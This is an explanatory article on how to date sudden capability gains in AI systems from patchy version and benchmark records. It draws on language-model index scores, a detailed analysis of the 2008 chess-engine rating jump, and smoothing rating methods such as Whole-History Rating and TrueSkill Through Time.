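# Dating capability jumps in AI systems from incomplete version histories and benchmark records

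## What a record must contain to date a capability jump

Dating a capability jump means working out, after the fact, when an AI system's ability at some task rose sharply, and by how much. Researchers seldom have an unbroken series of measurements. Developers retire old systems or never release them, different systems are tested on different benchmarks, and a test that separated strong systems from weak ones two years ago may now be too easy for all of them. The problem came up early in computer chess, where rating lists show a steep rise in 2008, and it has returned with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Dating jumps matters partly because, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes, some forecasters think progress could accelerate suddenly once AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. Checking for that requires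 distinguishing a true jump from a faster trend, a changed measurement or missing data.

### Versions, frontiers and jumps

The record needs a separate entry for each version, meaning each fixed state of a system, because one product name can cover several versions. On the research organisation Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.2 and the June 2023 version scores 121.9. The June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 130.0 and 134.3. Matching a score to the wrong version can shift the apparent date of a jump by months or suggest a jump that never happened.

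The frontier is the best performance that any version has reached up to a given date, so it can stay flat but never fall, even when newer versions do worse than older ones. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the ECI for roughly a year after March 2023, and by Epoch AI's count no later model has led for much more than three months. Epoch AI uses the word differently in its separate database of AI models, where a model is "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it) when it came out.

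A capability jump is a gain between two versions well above what the earlier trend predicts for the time between them. It is a level shift if progress then returns to its old rate from the new, higher level, and the start of an acceleration if the rate itself stays higher. The breakpoint is the estimated date at which a trend changes its level or slope. One way to estimate it is to fit straight lines to the scores and place the bends where the fit is best.

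### Which date a version carries

A version of an AI system can have several dates, including when its training ended, when its developer began using it internally, when it was announced, when it was released, if it was, and when it was tested. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the announcement. Anthropic began using an early version of its language model Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and risks. The card is dated 7 April, and Anthropic withheld the model from general release. A version history ordered by first internal use therefore places Mythos in February, one ordered by announcement places it in April, and one ordered by general release omits it.

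Unless otherwise noted, the card's scores come from the final snapshot, the last state of the model saved during training. Attaching those scores to the February date would credit an early version with a later version's results.

Even a public release can have several dates, depending on the region and the type of access. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, found that 11% reached the EU late or not at all, as did 7% in the UK. The Claude 3 Opus web app opened in the EU 71 days after the US, but software developers in both places got access on the same day.

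Databases tend to drop these distinctions. Epoch AI's database has a single field for the date of publication, announcement or release. If only the year is known, the entry reads 1 July, which can be wrong by six months; if only the day is missing, it reads the 15th. The ECI table dates a version labelled "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" to 25 January 2024. Discrepancies of weeks or months matter for language models, where a new version took the lead every month or two in the first half of 2026, though they would matter little for a technology that improves over decades.

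Which date to use depends on the question. The end of training is closest to when a capability first existed, general release is closest to when people could first use it, and the first test shows only when somebody knew about it. Switching between training and release dates moves the jump in time, and also changes its size unless the delay between the two is the same for every version.

### Dating by bounds

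A researcher can learn from the record only that the capability appeared after the last version that tests showed to lack it, and no later than the first version that tests showed to have it. An untested version sets no bound, and a version that failed with a poorly written prompt may still have had the capability.

Public records reliably show the latest date a capability could have appeared, but the earliest date they give holds only for the versions on record. If a released version can do a task in September, the capability existed by then, regardless of any unreleased versions. If a released version fails the task in April, an unreleased version that would have passed may already have existed in March.

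Scores from the two versions that bracket a jump don't show whether the capability rose gradually or suddenly. If those versions are three months apart, a six-week rise and an overnight one can produce the same two scores. Distinguishing them requires testing a version from in between, since retesting the same two won't help. A training snapshot could serve if the developer kept one.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, written for a project on sudden progress across many technologies, dates progress to the latest point at which it could have happened. If the researchers know only that progress happened between 2010 and 2015, they enter it at 2015. This avoids dating an achievement too early, but it can make five years of gradual progress look like a jump. To guard against this, they do not consider a point as a possible jump when they suspect that earlier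 data are missing.

A partial record can still be enough to show a jump. For the steamship *Great Eastern*, AI Impacts had no long series of the world's largest ships, but it had one for the Royal Navy, and a recent naval ship had been the largest in the world. The world record is always at least as high as the navy's, and the two were equal at that ship, so the world record could not have grown faster than the navy's before then. The *Great Eastern* was far above even the navy's trend.

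Bounds show when a system crossed a capability line, which can happen during ordinary progress. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point in November 2025, when incremental improvement "tips across an invisible capability line" and many harder coding problems open up. In Epoch AI's table, Opus 4.5 is about four points below the frontier trend for its date, and GPT-5.2, which the table dates to December, is between one and two points below. Willison may well be right about the coding problems, but the index provides no evidence that the models were improving faster than usual.

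### The size of a jump in years

To compare jumps on different scales, researchers convert them into time. Let the score rise from S₀ at time t₀ to S₁ at time t₁, and let the earlier trend gain r points a year. Then

jump size in years = (S₁ − S₀) / r − (t₁ − t₀).

The first term is the progress made, expressed in years of the old trend, and the second is the time that passed. In AI Impacts' example, a quantity that had been growing by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, a jump of 95 years. Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, a long standstill followed by a leap back onto the trend line doesn't count as a jump.

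The answer depends on the trend and the scale. If the same quantity had been growing by a third of one per cent a year, which is also 2 units at 600, the jump would shrink to about 81 years. AI Impacts lets researchers use their judgement to choose the trend, within some rules. A point needs at least two earlier points before it can count as a jump, and trends are treated as linear or exponential unless they are very clearly something else, with doubtful cases leaning towards exponential. AI Impacts also calls a jump "robust" only if it departs clearly from an established trend, since a surprise means little when the earlier points were few or scattered.

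With language models, whether a gain counts as a jump can depend on the trend it is compared with. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.3 ECI points higher than the June version, released four months earlier. Epoch AI fits a trend of 6 points a year to ordinary models and 14 to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The gain is four or five months more progress than the slower trend predicts, but no more than the faster trend predicts. The 90% confidence interval for the October score runs from 129.9 to 138.7, so the uncertainty in the gain is about as large as the gain.

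Changing the scale can also change the date of the breakpoint. Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in April 2024 on the ECI, but a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on the time horizon from METR, an evaluation organisation, which measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans. It found no acceleration on an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test.

### An invented example

Suppose scores on a test have been rising by 15 points a year. Version A scores 40 in January and version C scores 60 in September. The trend predicts a gain of 10 points over those eight months, but the actual gain is 20. The extra 10 points equal 10/15 of a year, or 8 months, of progress at the trend rate. From these two scores alone, the jump could have happened at any time between January and September.

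Now suppose that someone recovers version B, from April, and runs the test on it.

| Record | Interval | Gain | Trend predicts | Surplus | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C only | January to September | 20 | 10 | 10 | 8 months |
| B scored 42 | January to April | 2 | 3.75 | −1.75 | −1.4 months |
| B scored 42 | April to September | 18 | 6.25 | 11.75 | 9.4 months |
| B scored 50 | January to April | 10 | 3.75 | 6.25 | 5 months |
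| B scored 50 | April to September | 10 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 3 months |

If B scored 42, the jump came after April and is worth about 9.4 months. This is more than the 8-month surplus between A and C because B had fallen slightly behind the trend, and the surplus over the full interval includes that lag. If B scored 50, progress ran ahead of the old trend in both intervals, which looks more like an acceleration than a single jump. The total surplus is the same in both cases, so the scores of A and C alone can't distinguish them.

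A record that stops at C also can't distinguish a level shift from an acceleration without a later version, D. If D scores 65 the following January, progress has returned to 15 points a year and the jump was a level shift. If D scores 70, the pace of 30 points a year between A and C has continued. AI Impacts uses a rule of thumb that keeps the old trend after one surprise and starts a new, faster one after two in a row. Anyone using this rule can't recognise an acceleration until the second surprising version arrives.

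### Ratings from wins and losses

Points on a test are one kind of scale. In chess, and in public contests between chatbots, the raw material is who beat whom, and the scale is a rating. The Elo system, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for human players, predicts results from the difference d between two ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.64, a lead of 200 raises it to 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91, or odds of ten to one.

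The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry model with strength expressed on a logarithmic scale. The Bradley-Terry model gives each player a positive strength γ and sets the probability that A beats B at γA / (γA + γB). Replacing each strength with 10^(R/400), where R is the player's rating, and dividing the numerator and denominator by A's strength gives the Elo formula. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents the same derivation as a change of base and a rescaling, and *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) also treats the two prediction rules as mathematically equivalent.

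Bradley-Terry and Elo ratings are usually computed differently. A Bradley-Terry fit can use all the games at once, while classical Elo goes game by game, moving each rating by a fixed fraction of the gap between the actual and expected scores. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) describes this as stochastic gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry likelihood, meaning that each update moves the ratings towards values that would have made the result more probable. This complicates dating, because if a program improves overnight and keeps its old name, its Elo rating needs many games to catch up, and the list shows a gradual rise instead of a sudden jump.

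Only differences between ratings have meaning. Adding 500 to every rating in a pool multiplies every γ by the same factor, which cancels, so the predictions don't change. The scale therefore needs an anchor, a value fixed by convention. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a contest between things that AI models have built, sets the mean rating at 1000. Two lists with no common opponents have no common zero, so a 2700 on one cannot be compared with a 2900 on the other. If every program in a pool improved by the same amount on the same day, no rating would change.

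The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that one number captures a player's strength, so if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A should tend to beat C. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites a study by Oliveira and colleagues in which the model fitted the results of about 200 chess programs poorly. Part of a rating gain may therefore reflect which opponents a version played.

### Gaps in the record

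The gaps that stand in the way of a date fall into five kinds.

- Missing versions. When a version drops out, its gain passes to the next one on record, and the jump seems to come later than it did. Claude Mythos Preview does not appear in the ECI table, which uses data from 1 September 2026. GovAI also reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull two models, and outsiders cannot re-test a model they can no longer reach.

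- Missing scores. Ho and colleagues worked with 179 models and 38 tests but only 1,324 scores, fewer than a fifth of the possible pairs. That was after they had dropped every model with results on three tests or fewer.

- Changed test conditions. A score depends on the prompt, on the computing power available for each answer, and on the scaffold, the software around a model that hands it tools and lets it try again. Ho and colleagues note that the results they took from outside sources generally come from differing scaffolds. A better scaffold can lift a score with no change in the model, and it will look like a jump if it arrives together with a new version.

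- Saturation. Once scores come near the maximum, a test no longer separates versions, and a real jump leaves hardly a trace. Faulty questions can put that ceiling below 100%. The bottom of the scale has the same defect: two weak models can both score zero on a hard mathematics test although one is far better than the other, and steady progress then shows up as a sudden start when some later version gets its first answers right.

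- Selective publication. If developers publish only the successes, no version on record lacks the capability, and the earlier bound disappears. Researchers select as well. AI Impacts went looking for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, and warns that its collection is heavily skewed towards large jumps for that reason.

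## Chess engine rating lists and the jump of 2008

Computer chess has one of the longest public records of an AI capability. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rated chess engines, the programs that choose moves, from 1984 until the end of 2023. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* covers 162,991 games by 435 computers. The top rating rose fairly steadily for more than two decades, then jumped by about 300 points in 2008. The effects of software and hardware are easier to separate for this jump than for most, because the SSDF tested some engines on both its old and its new machines.

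### How the Swedish list works

Each entry on the list pairs a program with a machine, so one program on two computers has two ratings. Volunteers played the games at home at tournament speed, 40 moves in two hours, usually in 20-game matches. In a question-and-answer page from about 1995, the SSDF explained that it matched new programs against old ones as well as current rivals, because programmers tuned their programs' opening moves to beat the competitors they expected. It considered matches between opponents rated more than 400 points apart meaningless.

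The SSDF's software computed each rating from the opponents' average rating and the score against them, using Elo's formulas. Old games stayed in the calculation even after a computer left the published list. Each rating had a 95% interval. For example, Genius 3.0 on a 90 MHz Pentium was rated 2440, with an interval of 2391 to 2494. Early ratings could be well off, as with Mephisto Polgar, which was rated 2057 after 94 games and 1973 after 1,693. The SSDF noticed that the gap between the top and bottom of the list shrank as more games came in, but could not explain why.

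The SSDF anchored its list with several hundred games between programs and people in serious tournaments. It matched the scale to Swedish national ratings, which it estimated were about 150 points lower than American ones. As programs improved, the SSDF found it harder to arrange meaningful games against people.

### Shifts in the whole scale

The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page lists six reductions of the whole scale between 1985 and 1989, about 180 points in all, and another of 100 points in 2000, because the top programs' ratings looked too high compared with human players'.

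Surviving ratings confirm the change in 2000. Rebel 6 on a 90 MHz Pentium was rated 2415 in December 1996 and 2308 in the July 2020 list, which Sandin and Haworth (2020) published as *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund*. Hiarcs 2 on a 33 MHz 486 fell from 2208 in early 1995 to 2107 in the same list.

A series that mixes values from before and after the cut would show a false drop. The table of year-end leaders that most later writers use seems to avoid this error. It gives 2594 for the 1999 leader, Chess Tiger 12, close to that program's 2600 in the 2020 list. On the original scale, the 1999 figure would have been near 2700, and the table would show the top rating falling by almost 90 points in 2000.

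The cut did not change the spread of the ratings. In the debate before it, Tomic (2000) argued in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* that the list rated the top programs too high and the bottom ones too low relative to people. The programs shared their main strengths, such as short-range tactics and tuned opening books, and Tomic thought this magnified the rating differences between them. If so, a 300-point rise on an engine list corresponds to a gain of less than 300 points against human players.

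### Before 1984, and Deep Blue

There is very little evidence for earlier decades. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) found two charts, both without sources. One, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, rates a machine at about 800 in 1957. The other, by L. Stephen Coles, rates one above 1000 around 1950, several years before what AI Impacts cites as the first complete chess program.

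Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has no reliable rating. It won by 3½ to 2½, but six games are too few to establish relative strength. The SSDF considered even 40 too few to be sure which of two computers was better. The top program on the SSDF list at the end of 1997 ran on a home computer and was rated 2418, against roughly 2860 for Kasparov. The list therefore tracks the strongest programs on machines that hobbyists could own or borrow, and a jump on a supercomputer would not appear in it.

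Later datasets mostly copy the SSDF. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* took its figures from Wikipedia without verifying them. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) transcribed its values for 1985 to 2019 by hand from a Chess.com video, because the data were not available in another format, and took the later ones from archived SSDF pages. The video's figures also came mainly from the SSDF. If these series agree about 2008, that shows only that the numbers were copied correctly. They also have only one value per year, so they cannot show when in a year a change happened.

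### The rise of 2008

At the end of 2007, the top-rated engine was Rybka 2.3.1, with 2935 points. A year later it was Deep Rybka 3, with 3238. The top rating had risen by about 57 points a year since 1984, so the 303-point rise equaled 5.3 years of progress. Subtracting the year that passed leaves a jump of 4.3 years. AI Impacts also reports a four-year jump, which was below the ten years it was looking for but notable in an otherwise very regular series. Starting the trend in 1985 lowers the average gain to 50 points a year and raises the jump to five years.

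Rybka 2.3.1 ran on a 1.2 GHz Athlon, while Deep Rybka 3 ran on a four-core 2.4 GHz Q6600. The SSDF had used the Athlon for its leading entries since 2001 and upgraded after critics complained that its computers were substandard. The jump of 2008 therefore reflects both several years of hardware progress and a much stronger program.

Katja Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, separated the effects of the new program and the new hardware by looking at other lists. The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) and the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT) also jumped when Rybka 3 arrived, CEGT by around 200 points, and neither had changed its hardware. The average program on the SSDF list gained 120 points when the hardware changed, roughly the amount by which the SSDF's jump exceeded the others. Grace concluded that the new program and the new hardware had each produced a large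 jump. Subtracting the 120 points from the SSDF's 303-point jump leaves 183 points for the software.

Other lists help narrow the date, which the year-end series gives only as 2008. *CCRL 40/40, 40/4 and FRC lists updated (15-08-2008)* (2008) records that CCRL had rated Rybka 3 in some form by mid-August, and the SSDF list with Deep Rybka 3 on top came out on 26 September.

The pseudonymous writer hippke, replying to a reader of *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), called the 2008 jump an artifact of the Swedish (SSDF) list and said that similar lists lack it. Grace's comparison and CCRL's ratings on matching hardware contradict this. *CCRL update (15th May 2009)* (2009) rates Rybka 3 at 3232 and the earlier Rybka 2.2n2 at 3110. Only the jump's larger size was unique to the SSDF list.

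The other lists also have false jumps. Every top engine on CEGT lost about 200 points at the start of 2012, although the programs of 2011 were still available. Grace attributed this drop to a change of method. Graham Banks of CCRL told Grace that the late jumps on the CCRL list most likely came from experiments with its rating methods. The rise of 2008 is more credible because three groups of testers saw it at about the same time.

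### Splitting the jump

Soon after the September list, the SSDF also ran Deep Rybka 3 on the old Athlon, which makes it possible to separate the software's contribution to the jump from the hardware's. The first column of ratings below comes from ChessBase's *Rybka, Fritz lead on the computer rating lists*, and the second from the July 2020 list, after many more games.

| | Late 2008 or soon after | July 2020 |
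|---|---|---|
| Rybka 2.3.1 on the Athlon | 2925 | 2923 |
| Deep Rybka 3 on the Athlon | 3066 | 3072 |
| Deep Rybka 3 on the Q6600 | 3227 | 3194 |
| Gain from software | 141 | 149 |
| Gain from hardware | 161 | 122 |
| Total | 302 | 271 |

Hardware accounts for slightly more than half of the jump in the earlier ratings and 45% in the later ones. The difference is well within the errors. Deep Rybka 3 had played only 190 games on the Athlon at first, and its rating there was uncertain by about 50 points either way. The later software gain is 149 points, plus or minus about 40 if the errors are independent. The total jump also shrank by 31 points, mainly because Deep Rybka 3's rating on the Q6600 fell, although no program or machine had changed.

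Fully separating the effect of the program from that of the machine would require a rating for Rybka 2.3.1 on the Q6600, which none of these lists has. The new program might have gained more from the new machine than the old program would have, in which case part of the jump comes from the combination rather than from either one alone. Grace's subtraction in effect assumes that Rybka 2.3.1 would have gained as much as the average program, 120 points. That would raise its rating from 2925 to 3045, which is 182 points below Deep Rybka 3. On the Athlon, the gap was only 141 points.

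The 2020 list suggests that most of this disagreement was noise. It rates six programs under the same name on both machines: Deep Rybka 3, Naum 4, Deep Shredder 11, Deep Fritz 8, Deep Junior 8 and Wasp 2.01. They gain between 105 and 126 points from the Q6600, averaging 116, so Deep Rybka 3's gain of 122 is typical. Filling the gap with this average puts the software gain at 155 points on the new machine, against 149 on the old one. As a second check, *SSDF Rating List 2010-09-09* (Karlsson, 2010) rates Fritz 12 above Fritz 11 by 27 points on the Athlon and 37 on the Q6600. The effects of hardware and software therefore seem roughly additive, at least for engines of that period.

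"Hardware" here covers a doubled clock speed, four times as many cores and a move from a 32-bit to a 64-bit operating system. Grace used CCRL's tests of Rybka to estimate that each doubling of processors added 30 to 60 points and the 64-bit system about 30, which leaves up to 30 of the 120 points for clock speed. A program that could use only one core would have gained less from the upgrade.

Comparing jumps across lists also assumes that a rating point is the same size on each. According to a CCRL tester in the forum thread *Rybka 2.32 on an Athlon 1.2 GHZ could not be that high*, CCRL set its level in November 2006 so that engines common to both lists had the same average rating as on the SSDF list. Matching the averages doesn't make the spread of ratings match, so the SSDF's own test of one program on two machines is better evidence for the split than the difference between lists.

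### Whether the software jumped

The trend of 57 points a year includes gains from hardware upgrades, so it would be a mistake to remove hardware from the 2008 jump alone and conclude that the jump shrinks from four years of progress to about two. When the SSDF moved from a 450 MHz K6-2 to the Athlon in 2001, the top rating rose by about 100 points. In the 2020 list, the 2001 leader, Chess Tiger 14, is rated 76 points higher on the Athlon than on the K6-2. ChessBase's *Shredder tops the computer rankings* reports a similar gap of 71 points for Shredder 7. Most of the apparent progress in 2001 therefore came from faster hardware.

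The year-end leaders from 2001 to 2007 all ran on the Athlon, so their ratings give a software trend to compare with the software gain in Rybka 3. Their 2020 ratings rise from 2716 to 2923, or 34.5 points a year. Rybka 3's software gain of 149 points equals 4.3 years at that rate, which makes a jump of 3.3 years. Given the rating errors, the jump could plausibly be anywhere from about two to four and a half years. The software jump is nearly as many years as the jump in the raw record, although software accounts for only about half of the points.

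Rybka 3 got ahead of the trend in 2008, and the field took about five years to catch up, so the jump was neither a level shift nor the start of an acceleration. On the 2020 list, Deep Rybka 3 has a rating of 3194 on the Q6600, and Komodo 5.1, the leader at the end of 2013, has 3245, a gain of only 51 points in five years. Adding the 149 points gained in 2008 gives 200 points for the six years after 2007, compared with 207 for the six years before. Someone with ratings only for 2001, 2007 and 2013 would therefore see a nearly straight line. Progress then picked up again. Stockfish 9, the leader in 2018, has 3444 on the same machine, a gain of about 40 points a year since 2013.

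In the year-end figures, the top rating falls from 3238 in 2008 to 3216 in 2011, although the highest rating reached to date cannot fall. This is probably because each figure comes from that year's list, and Deep Rybka 3's rating drifted down as it played more games. Taking all the ratings from a single late list removes this drift.

### Old engines on new machines, new engines on old ones

Researchers can re-test chess engines decades later, so they can separate hardware gains from software gains without relying on the tests the SSDF ran. They can run an old program on a modern computer to measure what hardware adds, or slow a modern program to the speed of an old computer to measure what software adds.

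In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of the chess machine Belle against each other at different search depths. He found that each extra level added about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and less above that. David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that searching one more level takes about six times the speed. At 200 points per level, that works out to 77 points per doubling of speed, close to the 70 that the SSDF found. Levy and Newborn also tried to show that faster hardware explained all of the best programs' improvement between 1978 and 1989. Grace considered this implausible because it would mean that software made almost no progress in eleven years.

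*Measuring hardware overhang* (hippke, 2020) estimated how well a modern chess engine would have played on older computers. The experiment used 10,000 simulated matches between Stockfish 8, slower copies of itself and older engines used for calibration. To imitate a slower computer, hippke limited the number of positions the engine could examine, then matched each limit to the processors of a given year. In the simulations, Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level of 2850 on a 100 MHz 486 processor from 1994. The dates could be off by up to two years, and hippke kept memory constant although old machines had much less of it.

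The sequel, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, replaced general processor benchmarks with speeds measured on Stockfish itself. The new estimate put Stockfish at Kasparov's level on hardware from 1997. Ordinary engines had reached that level on the home computers of about 2006, so better software was equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress. Halving the speed mattered much more at low speeds. Halving it from 17.5 million positions per move lowered Stockfish 8's rating by only 14 points, while the last halving, from about 8,500 positions, lowered it by 335. A fixed allowance such as 70 points per doubling can therefore be badly wrong far from the speeds at which it was measured.

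For the opposite test, hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) ran Rebel 6, a 1990s engine, on a modern server against Stockfish 13. Stockfish won all 1,000 games in the first run, which shows only that the gap is large. In a second run of 1,911 games, Rebel drew 18 and won none, from which hippke estimated a gap of 941 points, give or take 63. Stockfish's CCRL rating at that speed was 3630, which put Rebel at 2689 on the modern machine. Rebel's old rating was 2415, and hippke attributed the 274-point difference to hardware. That is 23% of the gap between Rebel on its old machine and Stockfish 13.

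But the 2415 rating comes from the SSDF list of December 1996, before the 100-point reduction, while CCRL took its level from the 2006 SSDF scale. With Rebel's later rating of 2308, the hardware gain becomes 381 points and its share rises to 29%. This correction depends on how well the two lists are linked, but ignoring the recalibration had understated the hardware gain by more than a quarter.

The hardware share also depends on the period. Stockfish 13 came out eight years after Stockfish 3, and hippke compared them by giving the older version eight times the computing power, about what a good processor gained in that time. This closed 189 points of the gap, half the difference CCRL lists between the two versions. According to hippke, the hardware share falls over longer periods because each further doubling of speed adds less.

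### Matches between versions of one engine

Those 189 points are half of the 379-point gap in CCRL's ratings. In the records of Stockfish's developers, who test new versions against old ones, the same gap is 631 points, which would cut the hardware share to 30%. With a 631-point lead, the newer version would be expected to score 97% against the older one, compared with 90% for a 379-point lead.

The Elo model assumes that a single number captures an engine's strength, which holds less well when two versions of the same engine play each other. They share most of their code, so they tend to judge positions alike and make the same mistakes. If the new version corrects one of those mistakes, the correction can decide many games, because the two differ in little else. Against an unrelated engine, other differences decide many of the games, so the correction matters less. Tomic's complaint about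 the whole Swedish list was a milder form of this argument.

How developers choose changes may add to the effect. They test mostly in very fast games, as hippke noted in a reply to readers of the 2021 sequel, because they cannot play thousands of long games after every edit. They keep changes that beat the previous version in these games, even if the changes help less against other opponents at tournament speed. If this slightly overstates the gain from each release, the excess accumulates when the gains are added together. The ladder of speeds in hippke's sequel carries a similar risk because it consists of matches between an engine and a slowed-down copy of itself.

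A mixed list limits this inflation, but the measured size of a gain can still differ between lists. In the forum discussion *Progress over the last 18 years* (2024), Banks put the gap between Spike 1.1 and Stockfish 17 at 950 points on one CCRL list. Another participant cited more than 1,100 on CEGT and pointed out that the figure depends on the testing group and the program that calculates the ratings.

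In 2020 Stockfish 12 began to use a neural network, a program trained on examples, to evaluate positions. The SSDF list shows little change that year. Stockfish 11 was rated 3558 in July, with an error of more than 40 points either way, and Stockfish 12 led at the end of the year with 3573, only 15 points higher. The developers' total gain of 631 points includes the change, but it spans Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13, so we can't tell from it how much came in 2020. Dating a jump to that year would require results for each release, preferably against unrelated engines.

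Neural evaluation also makes the split between hardware and software less clear. Training the network takes computing power before any game begins, and in a match on equal machines the gain from that power appears as better software. hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* found that Leela Chess Zero, another neural engine, was less suited to slow processors than Stockfish 8, and that a large network might not run on an old machine at all. Paul Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) therefore treated software adapted to bigger computers as a separate source of progress. This progress appears as a software gain when both engines run on a new machine, but some or all of it disappears when they run on an old one.

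## Rating past players from sparse results, 2006 to 2011

Testers of chess engines can fill gaps in the record by running old programs and playing more games. Paul Morphy, the American master who died in 1884, can be rated only from his surviving games, and the same is true of an online program whose earlier versions no longer exist. Between 2006 and 2011, researchers found better ways to use such records. Some methods fitted all the results at once, and others graded the moves.

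### What running updates leave uncorrected

An Elo update changes the two players' current ratings after a game and leaves all earlier ratings alone. *TrueSkill Through Time* (Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues, 2008) describes a problem this causes. Suppose A beats B, and B later proves to be very strong by repeatedly beating a strong player, C. A's win was stronger evidence of skill than it seemed at the time, but A's rating for that date never rises. *Whole-History Rating* (Rémi Coulom, 2008) gives a similar case, in which two newcomers play only each other and then one of them gains points against established players. The other newcomer's rating should rise too, but it doesn't change when ratings are updated only for the players in each game.

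Landfried and Mocskos (2025), in a software paper also called *TrueSkill Through Time*, give an example of three games in which player a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. All three players start with a rating of 0 and a standard deviation of 6, and a lead of one unit means a 76% chance of winning. The example holds skill constant, so the three should be rated equal. Forward-only updates put a at 3.34 after the first game and −2.69 after the third, a fall of about six units even though a's skill did not change. When the fit uses all three games for every date, a's rating at the first game drops from 3.34 to 0, and its standard deviation shrinks from 4.99 to 2.40.

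Statisticians call the forward-only estimate "filtering" and the one that also uses later results "smoothing". *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2023) defines filtering as inferring present skill from the results so far. Someone pairing players for tonight's games needs that estimate, but someone dating a past jump already has the later results and loses information by ignoring them.

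### Whole-History Rating

Rod Edwards's Edo ratings of 2004 used an early smoothing method for chess. According to ChessBase's *historical chess ratings dynamically presented*, Edwards treated one player in different years as separate players, then linked them with imaginary drawn games. The draws pull the player's ratings in neighbouring years closer together, and one calculation rates every year at once.

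Coulom's Whole-History Rating rests on the same idea but works by the day. Each player has an unknown rating R for every date on which they played, and the method looks for the set of ratings that maximises

Σ log P(winner beats loser on that date) − Σ (R₂ − R₁)² / (2w²(t₂ − t₁)).

The first sum runs over all games, with P from the Bradley-Terry formula. The second runs over each player's pairs of consecutive playing dates, t₁ and t₂, and penalises changes in rating. The penalty assumes that strength follows a random walk, in which the variance of the change grows by w² a day. Coulom also gives each newcomer an imaginary win and an imaginary loss against a player rated zero, because otherwise someone who won every game would have an infinite rating.

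The computer updates the ratings in one player's whole history at a time, holding the opponents' ratings fixed, and cycles through the players until the ratings settle. Each rating is linked directly only to the same player's ratings on the previous and next dates, which keeps the calculation fast. Coulom fitted ratings to 10.8 million games by 213,426 players on KGS, an online server for the board game Go, in about seven minutes.

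Coulom tuned each method on 726,648 KGS games, then tested how often it predicted the winner in 2.3 million later ones. Whole-History Rating was right 55.79% of the time and Elo 55.12%. Glicko and TrueSkill, which update game by game but also track uncertainty, scored 55.52% and 55.54%. A method that gave older games less weight scored 55.70%, and its difference from Whole-History Rating was barely statistically significant. The margins are small partly because the server matches players of similar strength, which makes the winner hard to predict. The test also measures the accuracy of current ratings, so it is only indirect evidence that Whole-History Rating's estimates for past dates are accurate.

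Giving each player one rating for the whole period predicted 55.67% of games correctly, better than all three game-by-game methods. This surprised Coulom, because many KGS players were beginners who improved a great deal. His explanation was that experienced players outnumbered these beginners, and that the model wrongly uses the same w (how much ratings vary over time) for everyone.

That shared w is a serious problem for dating jumps, because a value tuned on thousands of steady human players makes the sudden arrival of a better program look almost impossible. The best value in the test was 14 Elo² per day, which allows a typical drift of about 70 points in a year. At that setting, a 300-point rise spread evenly over a year lowers the log-probability by about 9, while the same rise in a single day lowers it by about 3,200.

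### TrueSkill Through Time

Dangauthier and colleagues built their method on TrueSkill, the rating system of Microsoft's Xbox Live gaming service. Their method represents a player's skill in each year by a bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation. It assumes that a player performs somewhat above or below that skill in any one game, and that the better performance wins unless the two are close enough for a draw. It also assumes that skill drifts at random from one year to the next.

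The program first makes an ordinary forward pass, using each year's estimate as the starting point for the next. It then makes a backward pass, using later games to revise the estimates for earlier years. Before reusing any game or year, the program removes its previous effect so that nothing is counted twice. It repeats both passes until the estimates stop changing.

Dangauthier and colleagues applied this method to 3.5 million chess games played by about 206,000 players between 1850 and 2006. The model fit best when skill could drift by about 60 points a year, better than when skill was constant or completely independent from year to year. It rated Paul Morphy far above his contemporaries and strong even by the standards of the following 80 years. Bobby Fischer played no games for 20 years after 1972, and his rating became very uncertain over that period, then more certain near his 1992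 rematch with Boris Spassky. The top players' ratings rose noticeably from the 1980s.

Spassky's rating also depended on how the model treated draws. He was unusually good at forcing them, and a model with one draw margin for everybody rated him higher for it. Giving each player a separate margin lowered his rating and fitted the results much better. The same problem affects any long chess record, because stronger players draw more often. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) warns that counting each draw as half a win can make ratings unreliable for this reason.

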